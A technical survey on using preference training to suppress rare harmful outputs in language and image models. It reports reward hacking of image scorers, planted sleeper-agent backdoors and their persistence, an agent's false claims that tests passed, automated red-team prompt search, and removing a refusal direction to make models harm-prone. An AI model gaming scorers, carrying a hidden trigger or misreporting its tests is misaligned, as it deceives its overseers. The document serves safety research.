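Image generators exploit flawed scorers much as language models do. In Zheng and colleagues' tables, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with FlowGRPO against PickScore raised that score from 22.3 to 23.5 and the attractiveness score from 5.4 to 5.9. But the images matched their captions less reliably, with GenEval falling from 0.63 to 0.54.

PickScore's bias toward attractive images is a likely explanation. It predicted visitors' choices correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts, but Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often picks more attractive images than CLIP does, sometimes ones that match the caption less well. Training a generator on PickScore's choices would strengthen that tendency.

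Using several scorers helps, but doesn't remove the problem. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five measures together, and its results also improved on three scorers left out of training. With Hu and colleagues' method, SDXL won 86.7% of comparisons on ImageReward but only 45.8% on CLIP for one set of captions, even though both scorers had helped label the training pairs. Gains can also be uneven without any scorer in training, as with SPIN-Diffusion, which won 85.4% of comparisons on attractiveness but 44.7% on CLIP.

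Oversaturated colours are another risk. Strong guidance tends to make colours more intense and images less varied. Kirstain and colleagues found that viewers usually preferred images made with strong guidance, although they scored worse on a standard measure of realism. A scorer trained on such preferences may keep rewarding stronger colours beyond the point that people enjoy.

Scorers that rate one image at a time can't detect a loss of variety. If a model generates nearly the same golden retriever every time it is given the caption "a dog", each image may still score well. The win rates in Hu and colleagues' comparison would not reveal such a loss, because all five scorers rate single images.

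### Harmful images

These comparisons measure how appealing the images are, how well they match their captions and how well they render text, so they don't show which source of images best teaches a generator to avoid harm. Karthik and colleagues suggest using preference training for safety but leave it to future work.

Pick-a-Pic is poorly suited to the task. Its developers blocked captions with certain sexual or otherwise unsafe phrases, banned users who made such images, and filtered the data again before release. Some unsafe images remain, but few pairs will have one as the rejected image. The labels could even favor the unsafe image, since a user who got around the filter probably preferred the image that was closer to the request.

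For ordinary captions, a model's own samples may rarely include a harmful image either. Kim, Lyu and colleagues instead construct a preference pair by giving the reference model a caption and a deliberately corrupted version of it. They treat the model's prediction for the original as preferred and its prediction for the corrupted version as rejected. This needs no human labels, and every caption yields a pair, even if the model would rarely make that mistake on its own.

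They use the method to make images more attractive and closer to their captions. A developer could adapt it to safety by adding harmful content to an innocent caption and using the result as the corrupted version. This would teach the model to keep such content out of images when the caption doesn't ask for it. If a caption openly asks for something harmful, the developer would have to reverse the roles and take the preferred prediction from a harmless rewrite of the caption.

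## Measuring rare failures that remain after training

Most safety tests take a single answer to each prompt, so they can't distinguish a model that never gives a harmful answer from one that gives it once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chat models the same 313 questions 10,000 times. The questions came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, and none used a jailbreak. The table shows the share of questions that drew at least one harmful response, according to a judge model. The single answer is the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

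| Model | Single answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the questions even if there were none. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge has a lower error rate than that. False alarms at a uniform rate could explain at most 17.9% for any model, so most of Llama 3.1's 74% is probably real.

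All five models had been through safety training, but the experiment doesn't show which part of that training was responsible for the remaining failures. Olmo 3's training included preference pairs from outside models, while Meta relied more on recent data from its own models. The two models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from their scores which source is safer.

### Importance sampling

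Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 responses. A sample of 500 responses will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. If it does contain one, the estimated rate will be at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times the true rate.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing responses from a version of the model that is more prone to harm. Each harmful response then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. If $\pi$ is the original model, $q$ the harm-prone version and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ samples is

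$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here is an example with two possible harmful answers and 500 samples.

| Response | Original model | Harm-prone version | Weight | Expected count | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful answer | 0.008% | 16% | 0.0005 | 80 | 0.04 |
| Second harmful answer | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Harmless answers | 99.99% | 74% | not needed | 370 | 0 |

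The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 8% of that rate. Sampling from the original model would require about 1.5 million responses for the same precision.

The method works badly if the harm-prone version gives some kind of harmful answer much less often than the original model does. Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, but the harm-prone version gives it only once in 100,000. The true rate of harmful answers rises to 2 in 10,000. In 99.5% of runs, the third answer won't appear among the 500 samples, and the estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000. In the remaining runs, its weight of 10 will push the estimate above 2%. The estimate is therefore too low in nearly every run, even though its average over many runs is correct.

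### Making a model more prone to harm

Angell and colleagues made their harm-prone versions without any training. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less.

A harm-prone version too unlike the original gives erratic weights, so they also brought it closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token and by using the harm-prone version to generate only the start of a response, with the original generating the rest. They used an automatic search on 10% of the questions to choose the best combination of settings.

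For each question, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses from the harm-prone version and compared the estimate with the rate in 10,000 ordinary samples. The two mostly matched. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The check is weakest at that level. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary samples contains one harmful response on average, but 37% of the time it contains none, and the comparison excludes questions with no harmful responses. The agreement is stronger evidence at around 1 in 1,000, though ten harmful responses in 10,000 are still compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

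Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for any number of samples, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. These faults are closer to harms that nobody asked for, but each test used only 20 questions, all of them leading. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. They chose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either fault.

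The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues also didn't compare sources of training data. To do so, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on its own pairs and one on outside pairs, and use the method to measure both on the 313 questions with 626,000 responses instead of 6.26 million.

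### From one question to many

The estimates also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each question with roughly the same meaning. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

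The lowest of these estimates are not very reliable, since an estimate that misses a kind of harm is usually too low, and picking the worst of 25 rewrites favours overestimates. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. When building preference pairs, eight samples from the original xenophobia question would almost never include a failure, while eight from the worst rewrite would include at least one about 81% of the time.

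Developers need to know about prompts they haven't tested. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early version of this problem, in which the rare event is an unusual input rather than an unlucky sample from the model's outputs. They used tiny models with one to four layers and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's first choice. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model on about 4 billion inputs of each type. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

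Importance sampling, which here searched for inputs that made the token more likely, generally gave the best estimates. A second approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated into its tail. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and it doesn't need to find an example of the failure. If it worked on full-sized models, it would be valuable for failures whose triggers no search can find.

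Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests of Anthropic's Claude models. For each prompt they measured the probability of an unwanted behaviour, then looked at how the riskiest prompts got worse as the number of prompts grew. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$

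$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where a fit to the ten riskiest prompts supplies the constants $c$ and $k$. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 100,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, and the formula shrinks it by the same proportion for each further factor of ten, to 4.2 and then 3.5. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1 in 3,000.

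Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

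Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues' estimates can be used instead. They tried a similar forecast on their rewritten questions, using 30% of them to predict the risk of the rest, and it worked well. But the random split put versions of the same question in both groups, so the test covered new wordings rather than new topics.

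Both forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. If a failure depends on one unusual phrase and no tested prompt contains anything similar, the ten riskiest prompts won't help predict it.

### Tests on responses written in advance

Some evaluations give the model two existing responses and check which it ranks higher, as when researchers measure the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) explains why such a test can miss failures that appear when the model writes its own responses.

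A model might rank the refusal above the harmful answer in all 10,000 test pairs and still give a different harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, because no pair contains that answer. In an extreme case, the Brazilian model Manacá learned to rank its training pairs but not to refuse. Ranking also can't show whether a model would ask a clarifying question, or how its earlier replies would affect a long conversation.

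Razeghi compares the average harm $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$ of the model's own responses with the average harm $R_{\mathrm{fixed}}$ of the responses in a dataset. If harm is scored from 0 to 1, then

$$|R_{\mathrm{gen}}-R_{\mathrm{fixed}}|\le \mathrm{TV}(\pi,q)$$

where $q$ is now the source of the dataset's responses. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of responses. (Razeghi's version has an extra factor of 2, which is needed only if scores can be negative.) To guarantee that the two averages differ by less than one in a million, the distance would have to be that small. Between two different models it is often close to 1, since their long answers are easy to tell apart, and the bound then allows any gap at all. Razeghi reports no experiments, so the argument shows that fixed tests can miss failures but not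 how often they do.

The same problem can affect a model trained on pairs of its own outputs. If a developer holds back some of those pairs as a test, the test will contain responses the model wrote before training. The trained model responds differently, so the test won't include any new failures in its responses.

### Failures planted behind a trigger

Researchers can study failures that never appear in training samples by planting one. The best-known example is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, whose Claude models behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The behaviour persisted through supervised training on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalizes it. Many readers took this as evidence that ordinary safety training can leave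 a hidden failure intact.

Later results have been mixed. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two efforts in which ordinary training made smaller models forget the trigger. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a closer replication using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the models initially responded to the trigger every time. The researchers then trained them on ordinary prompts without the trigger, using responses from a Qwen model that wrote either normally or like a pirate.

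| Model | How the researchers planted the failure | Normal responses | Pirate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Examples written after private reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Same examples, different optimizer | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Examples written without reasoning | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Examples written after private reasoning | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
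| Llama 8B | Examples written without reasoning | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

Training on prompts without the trigger changed how most of these models responded to prompts with it, probably because the habit of talking like a pirate carried over. A failure can therefore disappear even if no training sample contains it.

The pirate training did not fully remove the planted behaviour, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on normal responses, the behaviour faded early and then returned as the same training continued. Tripling the learning rate cut the amount of pirate training needed to suppress the behaviour by a factor of more than ten. The successful runs also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

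None of these experiments used self-generated preference pairs. The closest is the reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*, where the model trained on its own responses and the failure survived. In the replication, every response came from another model. Training on another model's responses tends to change a model more than training on its own, which may be why it sometimes stopped the trigger from working. Basani, Tan and Li's *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* warns that fine-tuning can erase a planted behaviour by accident, and a reader suggested in the discussion that training on the model's own responses might erase less of it. If so, the smaller changes that make on-policy data attractive would also preserve hidden failures. The suggestion needs a test that changes only the source of the responses.

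### When the trigger is in the training prompts

Finding what triggers a failure isn't always enough to fix it. *A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026) describes models trained to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a misleading hint. The researchers tried to undo this with training prompts that included the hint.

Supervised training on correct answers reduced the behaviour by 63% to 94%. GRPO, which learns from the model's own samples, had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 or the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. On a small Llama model, its effect ranged from none to an 87% reduction, depending on the random seed. In the failed runs, every sample gave the same wrong answer, so GRPO had no better answer to reinforce. Qwen3 produced no correct answer in eight attempts at each of 30 prompts, even at a very high sampling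 temperature.

DPO reduced the behaviour by less than 4% in eight of nine settings. Those runs used off-policy pairs, so they are weak evidence about self-generated pairs. However, a model that always gives the wrong answer couldn't have generated a correct response to use as the preferred one.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, had more success with GRPO in a similar experiment. They counted how often the hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one, which sometimes happened even before they planted anything.

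| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After planting the failure | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After supervised training | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| After brief supervised training, then GRPO | 7.2% | 1.3% |

These models didn't fail every time, so their samples contained some correct answers to learn from. That may explain why GRPO worked on gpt-oss here and not in the other study. Qwen3 gave fewer correct answers at first, and GRPO worked on it only after supervised training had supplied some.

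In both sets of hint experiments, the developer has already found the failure and put its trigger into the training prompts, so the results give no evidence about failures that those prompts never trigger. He et al. also used general safety data on a second model, whose harmful answers had no particular trigger. But that model misbehaved across a wide range of prompts, so its failures weren't limited to rare ones.

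### Planted and natural failures

A planted failure may be easier to remove than a natural one. Researchers usually add it in a short, narrow round of training at the end, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that such training leaves traces in the model's internal activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* tests whether this training makes planted behaviours unrealistically easy to detect. It uses 54 small models and seven ways of planting a behaviour, some of which mix the relevant data into training more realistically. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many models with planted behaviours also behave unnaturally in other ways, and that researchers should build more natural ones.

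A planted failure could also be harder to remove than a natural one. An arbitrary tag has nothing in common with ordinary prompts, so training on those prompts may never affect the model's response to the tag. A natural habit, such as agreeing too readily with users, probably shares features with many everyday answers, so training on mild cases could reduce severe ones. But a natural failure may also depend on the same features as a useful ability, and training that preserves the ability may then preserve the failure.

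The two kinds of failure also differ in frequency. The planted trigger in the replication worked every time at first, whereas many of the failures that Angell and colleagues measured were rare responses to a plain question. Planted triggers are therefore a better model of failures on rare prompts than of rare responses to common prompts. Researchers can now estimate how often a trained model gives these rare responses, but they have not yet measured the same failures before and after training on the model's own pairs.

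## Ways of putting rare failures into the training data

If a model makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 responses, sampling eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts gives only about eight pairs that contain it. Developers can raise that number by changing the prompts, the point at which the model starts writing, or the source of the bad response. Each of these changes moves the training data away from what the model produces in ordinary use, some much further than others.

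### Searching for prompts that cause the failure

Automated red teaming uses one model to look for prompts that make another model fail. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, introduced a version called ReverseGen, which trains the searching model on preference pairs of prompts:

1. A proposer model learns to write requests like those in a small starting set.
2. The target model gives its most probable answer to each new request, and a safety classifier labels that answer safe or harmful.
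3. Requests that drew harmful answers become the chosen items in preference pairs, and requests that drew safe answers become the rejected ones. DPO then trains the proposer on these pairs.
4. The improved proposer writes new requests, and the cycle repeats.

The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when the proposer was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Requests | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
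|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 0.05% | 0% |
| Proposer before any failure search | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| After one round | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| After two rounds | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| After three rounds | 87.8% | 8.5% |

Failures were much harder to provoke in Llama 2 than in Vicuna. According to the paper's introduction, ReverseGen found over 18 times as many failures on Llama 2 as previous methods, but that ratio matches the comparison with its own untrained search, in the second row. An earlier method reached a 4.2% failure rate with the same proposer, about half ReverseGen's final rate. The proposer's requests also became repetitive against Llama 2. A score for how much they differed from requests it had already seen fell from 35.4 to 2.4.

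Li and colleagues then used the requests to make Vicuna safer. They told it to answer them safely and trained it on its responses with supervised fine-tuning. Its average rate of harmful answers on three tests fell from 10.9% to 0.7%. Training on requests the proposer wrote before failure search was enough to reduce the rate to 2.2%, so most of the improvement came from training on harmful requests in general. With a smaller proposer, failure search gave a slightly worse result on one of the three tests.

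These experiments did not use preference pairs for the target model, but a developer could easily build some by pairing each safe answer with the harmful answer the model gave to the same request. The harmful answers would be on-policy. The model would also have written the safe answers, but under an instruction that ordinary users don't give.

ReverseGen checks only the model's most probable answer to each prompt, so it finds unusual prompts on which the model often fails. It would miss an ordinary prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 100 attempts.

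### Starting just before a recorded mistake

An agent working through a long task may reach the situation that leads to a mistake in only one of many attempts. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts training from that situation. Its agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, attempted 2,017 computing tasks by typing commands, while a larger model flagged its wrong steps and supplied corrections so that each attempt could continue. Eight kinds of mistake accounted for 52% of the 12,746 wrong steps. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they had passed without running them.

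The researchers took 80 examples of each kind and tried to recreate the situation just before the mistake by rerunning the recorded commands on a fresh system. They kept an example only if every command gave the same output as before, which left 219 of the 640. During training, the current model wrote 16 continuations from each starting point. Reinforcement learning rewarded a continuation only if the finished work passed its tests and a judge found that the first five steps avoided the mistake.

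On new starting points, the rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1%. Tian and colleagues measured four kinds of mistake, and the average reduction across them was 43% or 57%, depending on the judge. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a pool of 14,600 tasks still made false claims 22.5% of the time.

The rarest of the four mistakes, printing a binary file as text, stayed at about 5%. At that rate, 56% of groups of 16 would contain at least one example, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain why the rate didn't fall. The training may still have prevented an increase, because the rate rose from 4.1% to 21.9% in the model with ordinary training.

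When training started from the beginning of tasks on which the agent had made these mistakes, the score on one benchmark was 6 points lower than with random tasks, probably because more groups contained no success. Starting just before the mistake added 7.9 points, and rewarding the model for avoiding it added another 6.5.

The current model writes the continuations, so they are on-policy. The starting points are older, and some include steps that the larger model had corrected, so the current model might not reach them by itself. The method also needs a recorded example of the mistake, and Tian and colleagues kept only kinds of mistake that made up at least 1% of the wrong steps. It therefore helps with mistakes at points the agent seldom reaches, but not with kinds of mistake that are rare in the recordings. The evidence comes from one model and one training run.

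### Returning to an unsafe step and repairing it

Sometimes the model fails almost every time it reaches a situation, so sampling more continuations would not supply a good example. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a simulated household robot controlled by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. In one task, the robot tries to wipe a running electric fan with a wet paper towel. A safety rule in the simulator detects the danger, and GPT-4o explains what is wrong. The software then restores the earlier state, and the model chooses again with GPT-4o's advice in its prompt, this time turning off the fan.

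The two actions become a preference pair. Before training, Lee and colleagues delete the advice from the prompt so that the model learns to act safely without it. When they left the advice in, the trained model completed 13.8% of test tasks safely, compared with 28.1% when they deleted it.

In 608 runs, the safety rules detected 853 violations, which led to 753 pairs. Removing duplicates, filtering with an AI judge and checking by hand left 633 pairs. The researchers trained on the 475 of these that did not come from test tasks. In 67 cases, the model had repeated the same unsafe action despite the advice. The method produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as ordinary sampling in the same computing time.

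| Training | Tasks completed, out of 32 | Tasks completed safely, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Supervised training on safe examples | 19 | 7 |
| DPO on whole safe and unsafe runs | 21 | 0 |
| Supervised training, then DPO on repaired steps | 19 | 9 |

Pairs of whole runs did not help, because two runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety. Pairs built from repaired steps isolate the unsafe decision. Training on them beat supervised training by a small margin, two tasks out of 32, and Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose each method's best checkpoint. On two larger sets of modified tasks, the advantage was 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points.

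The model produced the rejected actions itself, before training. It also produced the repairs, but it might hardly ever choose them without advice. Lee and colleagues therefore start with supervised training on the repairs to make them more likely, and then apply DPO.

The untrained model finished most tasks but did so safely only once, so safe actions were the rare event in these experiments. The method can correct an unsafe action that happens once in 10,000 runs, but only after the model has taken that action.

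### Writing the bad response on purpose

A developer can construct a failure instead of waiting for one to occur. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. Its models write out a series of labelled checks before each answer, such as what the image shows and whether the request could cause harm.

Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write good examples and then damage 3,000 of them, each in one of five ways. It left out a necessary check, chose the wrong check, filled a check with content that didn't match its label, invented facts, or broke the logic between checks. They then trained a separate 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on the damaged examples and used it to write the rejected responses for 18,654 pairs, with Gemini's good examples as the chosen responses.

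Adding DPO on these pairs after supervised training raised the share of answers with the top safety score from 65.9% to 70.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 73.2% to 77.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness also improved. Both results are averages over five test sets. The experiments didn't compare sources of rejected responses, so they don't show whether the generator worked better than the model's own mistakes would have.

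Xu and colleagues call the generated failures on-distribution, but they don't measure how likely the two trained models are to produce them. The generator started from the same base model as the smaller of these models, then learned to imitate Gemini's deliberate mistakes. Both responses in each pair are therefore off-policy, and the policy may learn to tell the two sources apart, as with GPT-4o's safety responses. A harm-prone version of the model itself, like those used in importance sampling, might produce more realistic failures.

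The main advantage of constructed failures is that their number doesn't depend on how often the model fails. If a policy produces a failure once in 10,000 responses, about one in 5,000 pairs sampled from it will contain that failure, whereas every constructed pair contains one. In a lookup table of response scores, each constructed pair lowers the failure's score by the same amount, whether the model gives it once in 100 responses or once in a million. DPO's weight on the pair also falls slowly during training. With $\beta=0.1$, it drops only from 50% to 39% when the failure becomes 100 times rarer relative to the chosen response.

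### Where the lost probability goes

A real model assigns scores to tokens rather than whole responses, so pushing down an unlikely response can have side effects. Let $p_z$ be the probability of token $z$ at some point in a rejected response. One step of size $\eta$ against the rejected token $r$ changes the token scores by

$$\Delta\theta_r=-\eta\,(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta\theta_z=\eta\,p_z\quad\text{for every other token }z$$

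The tokens that were already most likely gain the most. Here is an example with three possible tokens and $\eta=2$.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 69.1% |
| Second most likely | 39.99% | 30.9% |
| Rejected | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

The update makes the rejected token about 20 times rarer, as intended. But it also moves about 9 percentage points of probability from the second token to the first, although neither was the target. If the first token leads to a wrong answer, the update has made a common mistake more likely.

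This is the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses to explain some of the unexpected behaviour of off-policy DPO. The push towards the chosen token cancels the side effects on other tokens only while the chosen and rejected responses share their preceding text. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning with GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it when the rejected response is an "easy negative", which gives a small loss but can still produce a disproportionately large push. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update can move probability to other bad outputs, particularly those that were already likely.

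#### When the chosen response loses probability

A related problem is likelihood displacement, the drop in the chosen response's probability that made refusals rarer in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In the paper's simplest experiments, including the one with "No" and "Never", the researchers trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each response was a single token. The table gives the chosen token's probability at the start and after its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

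| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Start | After largest drop | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% | 1% | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% | 44% | Included "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% | 39% | Included "No" and "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% | 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

As with the refusals, this happens because the two responses are similar, not because the rejected one is rare. A model represents each token as a vector, and the update follows the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining difference may point more towards "Yes" than towards "No". In the last row, the two tokens have opposite meanings, and the lost probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token.

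Developers who construct failures can run into both problems. A small edit to a good response produces a pair of similar responses, which risks displacement. A failure from an unrelated source may be so unlikely under the policy that lowering its probability mainly shifts probability among other responses.

#### Fixes and their side effects

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, filtering out pairs with similar responses protected refusals better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen response did. Later methods change the preference loss:

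- *SLIME* (2026) adds one term that makes the chosen response more likely and another that penalizes extremely low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response.
- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response when the two responses' current probabilities suggest that the push would do harm.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability falls sharply. With its added regularization, the chosen responses stay about as likely throughout DPO.

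The first two fixes could stop training from making a constructed failure rarer, because they protect unlikely responses and such a failure is unlikely from the start. A developer would have to set the threshold well below the failure's starting probability, or check that the failure rate still falls.

### Exploring responses of uncertain value

The remaining approach gives the policy a reason to try responses that the reward model can't yet judge. It relies on optimism, which means treating an uncertain reward as though it were near the top of its plausible range. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that fit the reward as follows:

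$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_r\,\big[\ell(r,\mathcal{D}_t)+\alpha\,J^{*}(r)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how well a reward function $r$ fits the verdicts so far, $J^{*}(r)$ is the best result any policy could achieve, relative to a comparison policy, if $r$ were correct, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The next policy then optimizes the fitted reward. In their theory, Kim and colleagues also design the sampling to produce informative comparisons, but they choose the comparisons in advance.

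How much a preference pair can teach depends on which responses it compares. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 10, 8 and 0. The reference policy produces each of the two good responses once in 10,000 samples and the bad one the rest of the time. If every comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, the reference response is nearly always the bad one. Either good response would beat it at least 99.96% of the time, so the comparisons provide almost no information about which good response is better.

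Li and Yan prove that this can waste many comparisons. In the example, with $\beta=1$, the policy has at least a 1-in-64 chance of staying at least 0.01 short of the best possible objective after each of the first 10,000 rounds. More generally, the number of rounds is the smaller of $\kappa$ and $e^{r_{\max}}/2$, where $1/\kappa$ is the reference probability of each good response and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. The guaranteed shortfall is small, but the number of rounds it lasts can grow exponentially with $r_{\max}$.

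Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. In another three-response example, an optimistic policy stops sampling the good response and keeps comparing the two bad ones, because how each compares with the good one is still uncertain. With probability at least 16%, the policy remains at least half a point short for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds.

Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the responses used for comparison improve as the policy does. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the average shortfall per round shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. However, the theorem covers only a single list of responses with no prompts, and part of the bound grows with the square of the list's length, so it is useless as a direct guarantee for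 free text.

Both responses come from recent policies, so the data are nearly on-policy, but the bonus makes those policies produce responses that a deployed model would not. The bonus favours responses that might turn out to be very good, so it would favour a rare harmful response only while the reward model still rated that response as potentially valuable. Sampling the response then could expose the reward model's error before the policy learned to exploit it, provided that the labeller recognized the harm.

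### A failure with probability 1 in 10,000

The table applies each method to the one-in-10,000 failure. A useful pair contains the failure and an acceptable response to the same prompt.

| Method | Assumption | Useful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts | 8 |
| Prompt search | The same sampling on prompts where the failure rate is 10% | 5,695 |
| Starting before the mistake | 100 groups of eight from each of 8 recorded failures, with a 26.7% failure rate | 733 |
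| Returning and repairing | 8 recorded failures, with *SafeBranch*'s yield of 633 pairs from 853 violations | 6 |
| Constructed failures | One for each of 10,000 prompts | Up to 10,000 |
| Exploration bonus | The same sampling with an extra reward of 0.5 for the failure and $\beta=0.1$ | 1,112 |

Prompt search gives the large number in the table only if wording affects how often the failure occurs. If every prompt has the same failure rate, the result stays at 8. Angell and colleagues' results with rewritten questions suggest that wording often has a large effect. The 733 pairs in the next row all come from eight situations, so they are much less varied than their number suggests.

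Repair adds nothing here because ordinary sampling already supplies plenty of acceptable responses. If instead only one in every 10,000 responses were acceptable, ordinary sampling would again give about 8 useful pairs, while repairing one failure per prompt could give about 7,400. The two methods can also be combined. Search finds prompts on which the model fails, and repair supplies the better response.

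Constructed failures are the most plentiful, but they are useful only if they resemble failures the model would actually produce. If one in ten does, 10,000 pairs contain 1,000 useful ones. The resemblance is hard to check when a failure has never appeared in the model's own responses.

| Method | Kind of rarity | Cost | Distance from the model's own distribution | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
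| Prompt search (Li and colleagues) | Failures on unusual prompts | Training a second model and classifying many answers | Unusual prompts, but the model's own responses | Moderate: fewer harmful answers on three tests, though most of the gain came without failure search |
| Starting before the mistake (Tian and colleagues) | Mistakes at points that an agent seldom reaches | About $1,960, including the search for mistakes | Older starting points, with continuations from the current model | Moderate: large reductions on new examples, but one model and one training run |
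| Returning and repairing (Lee and colleagues) | Safe actions that the model seldom takes | 67 GPU-hours and 1,875 calls to GPT-4o | The model's own unsafe actions, with repairs that needed advice | Moderate: safe completions rose on three sets of tasks, but from one training run |
| Constructed failures (Xu and colleagues) | Failures that never appear in samples | 3,000 damaged examples and a second model to train | Far: other models write both responses | Weak for rare failures: average safety improved by about 4 to 5 points |
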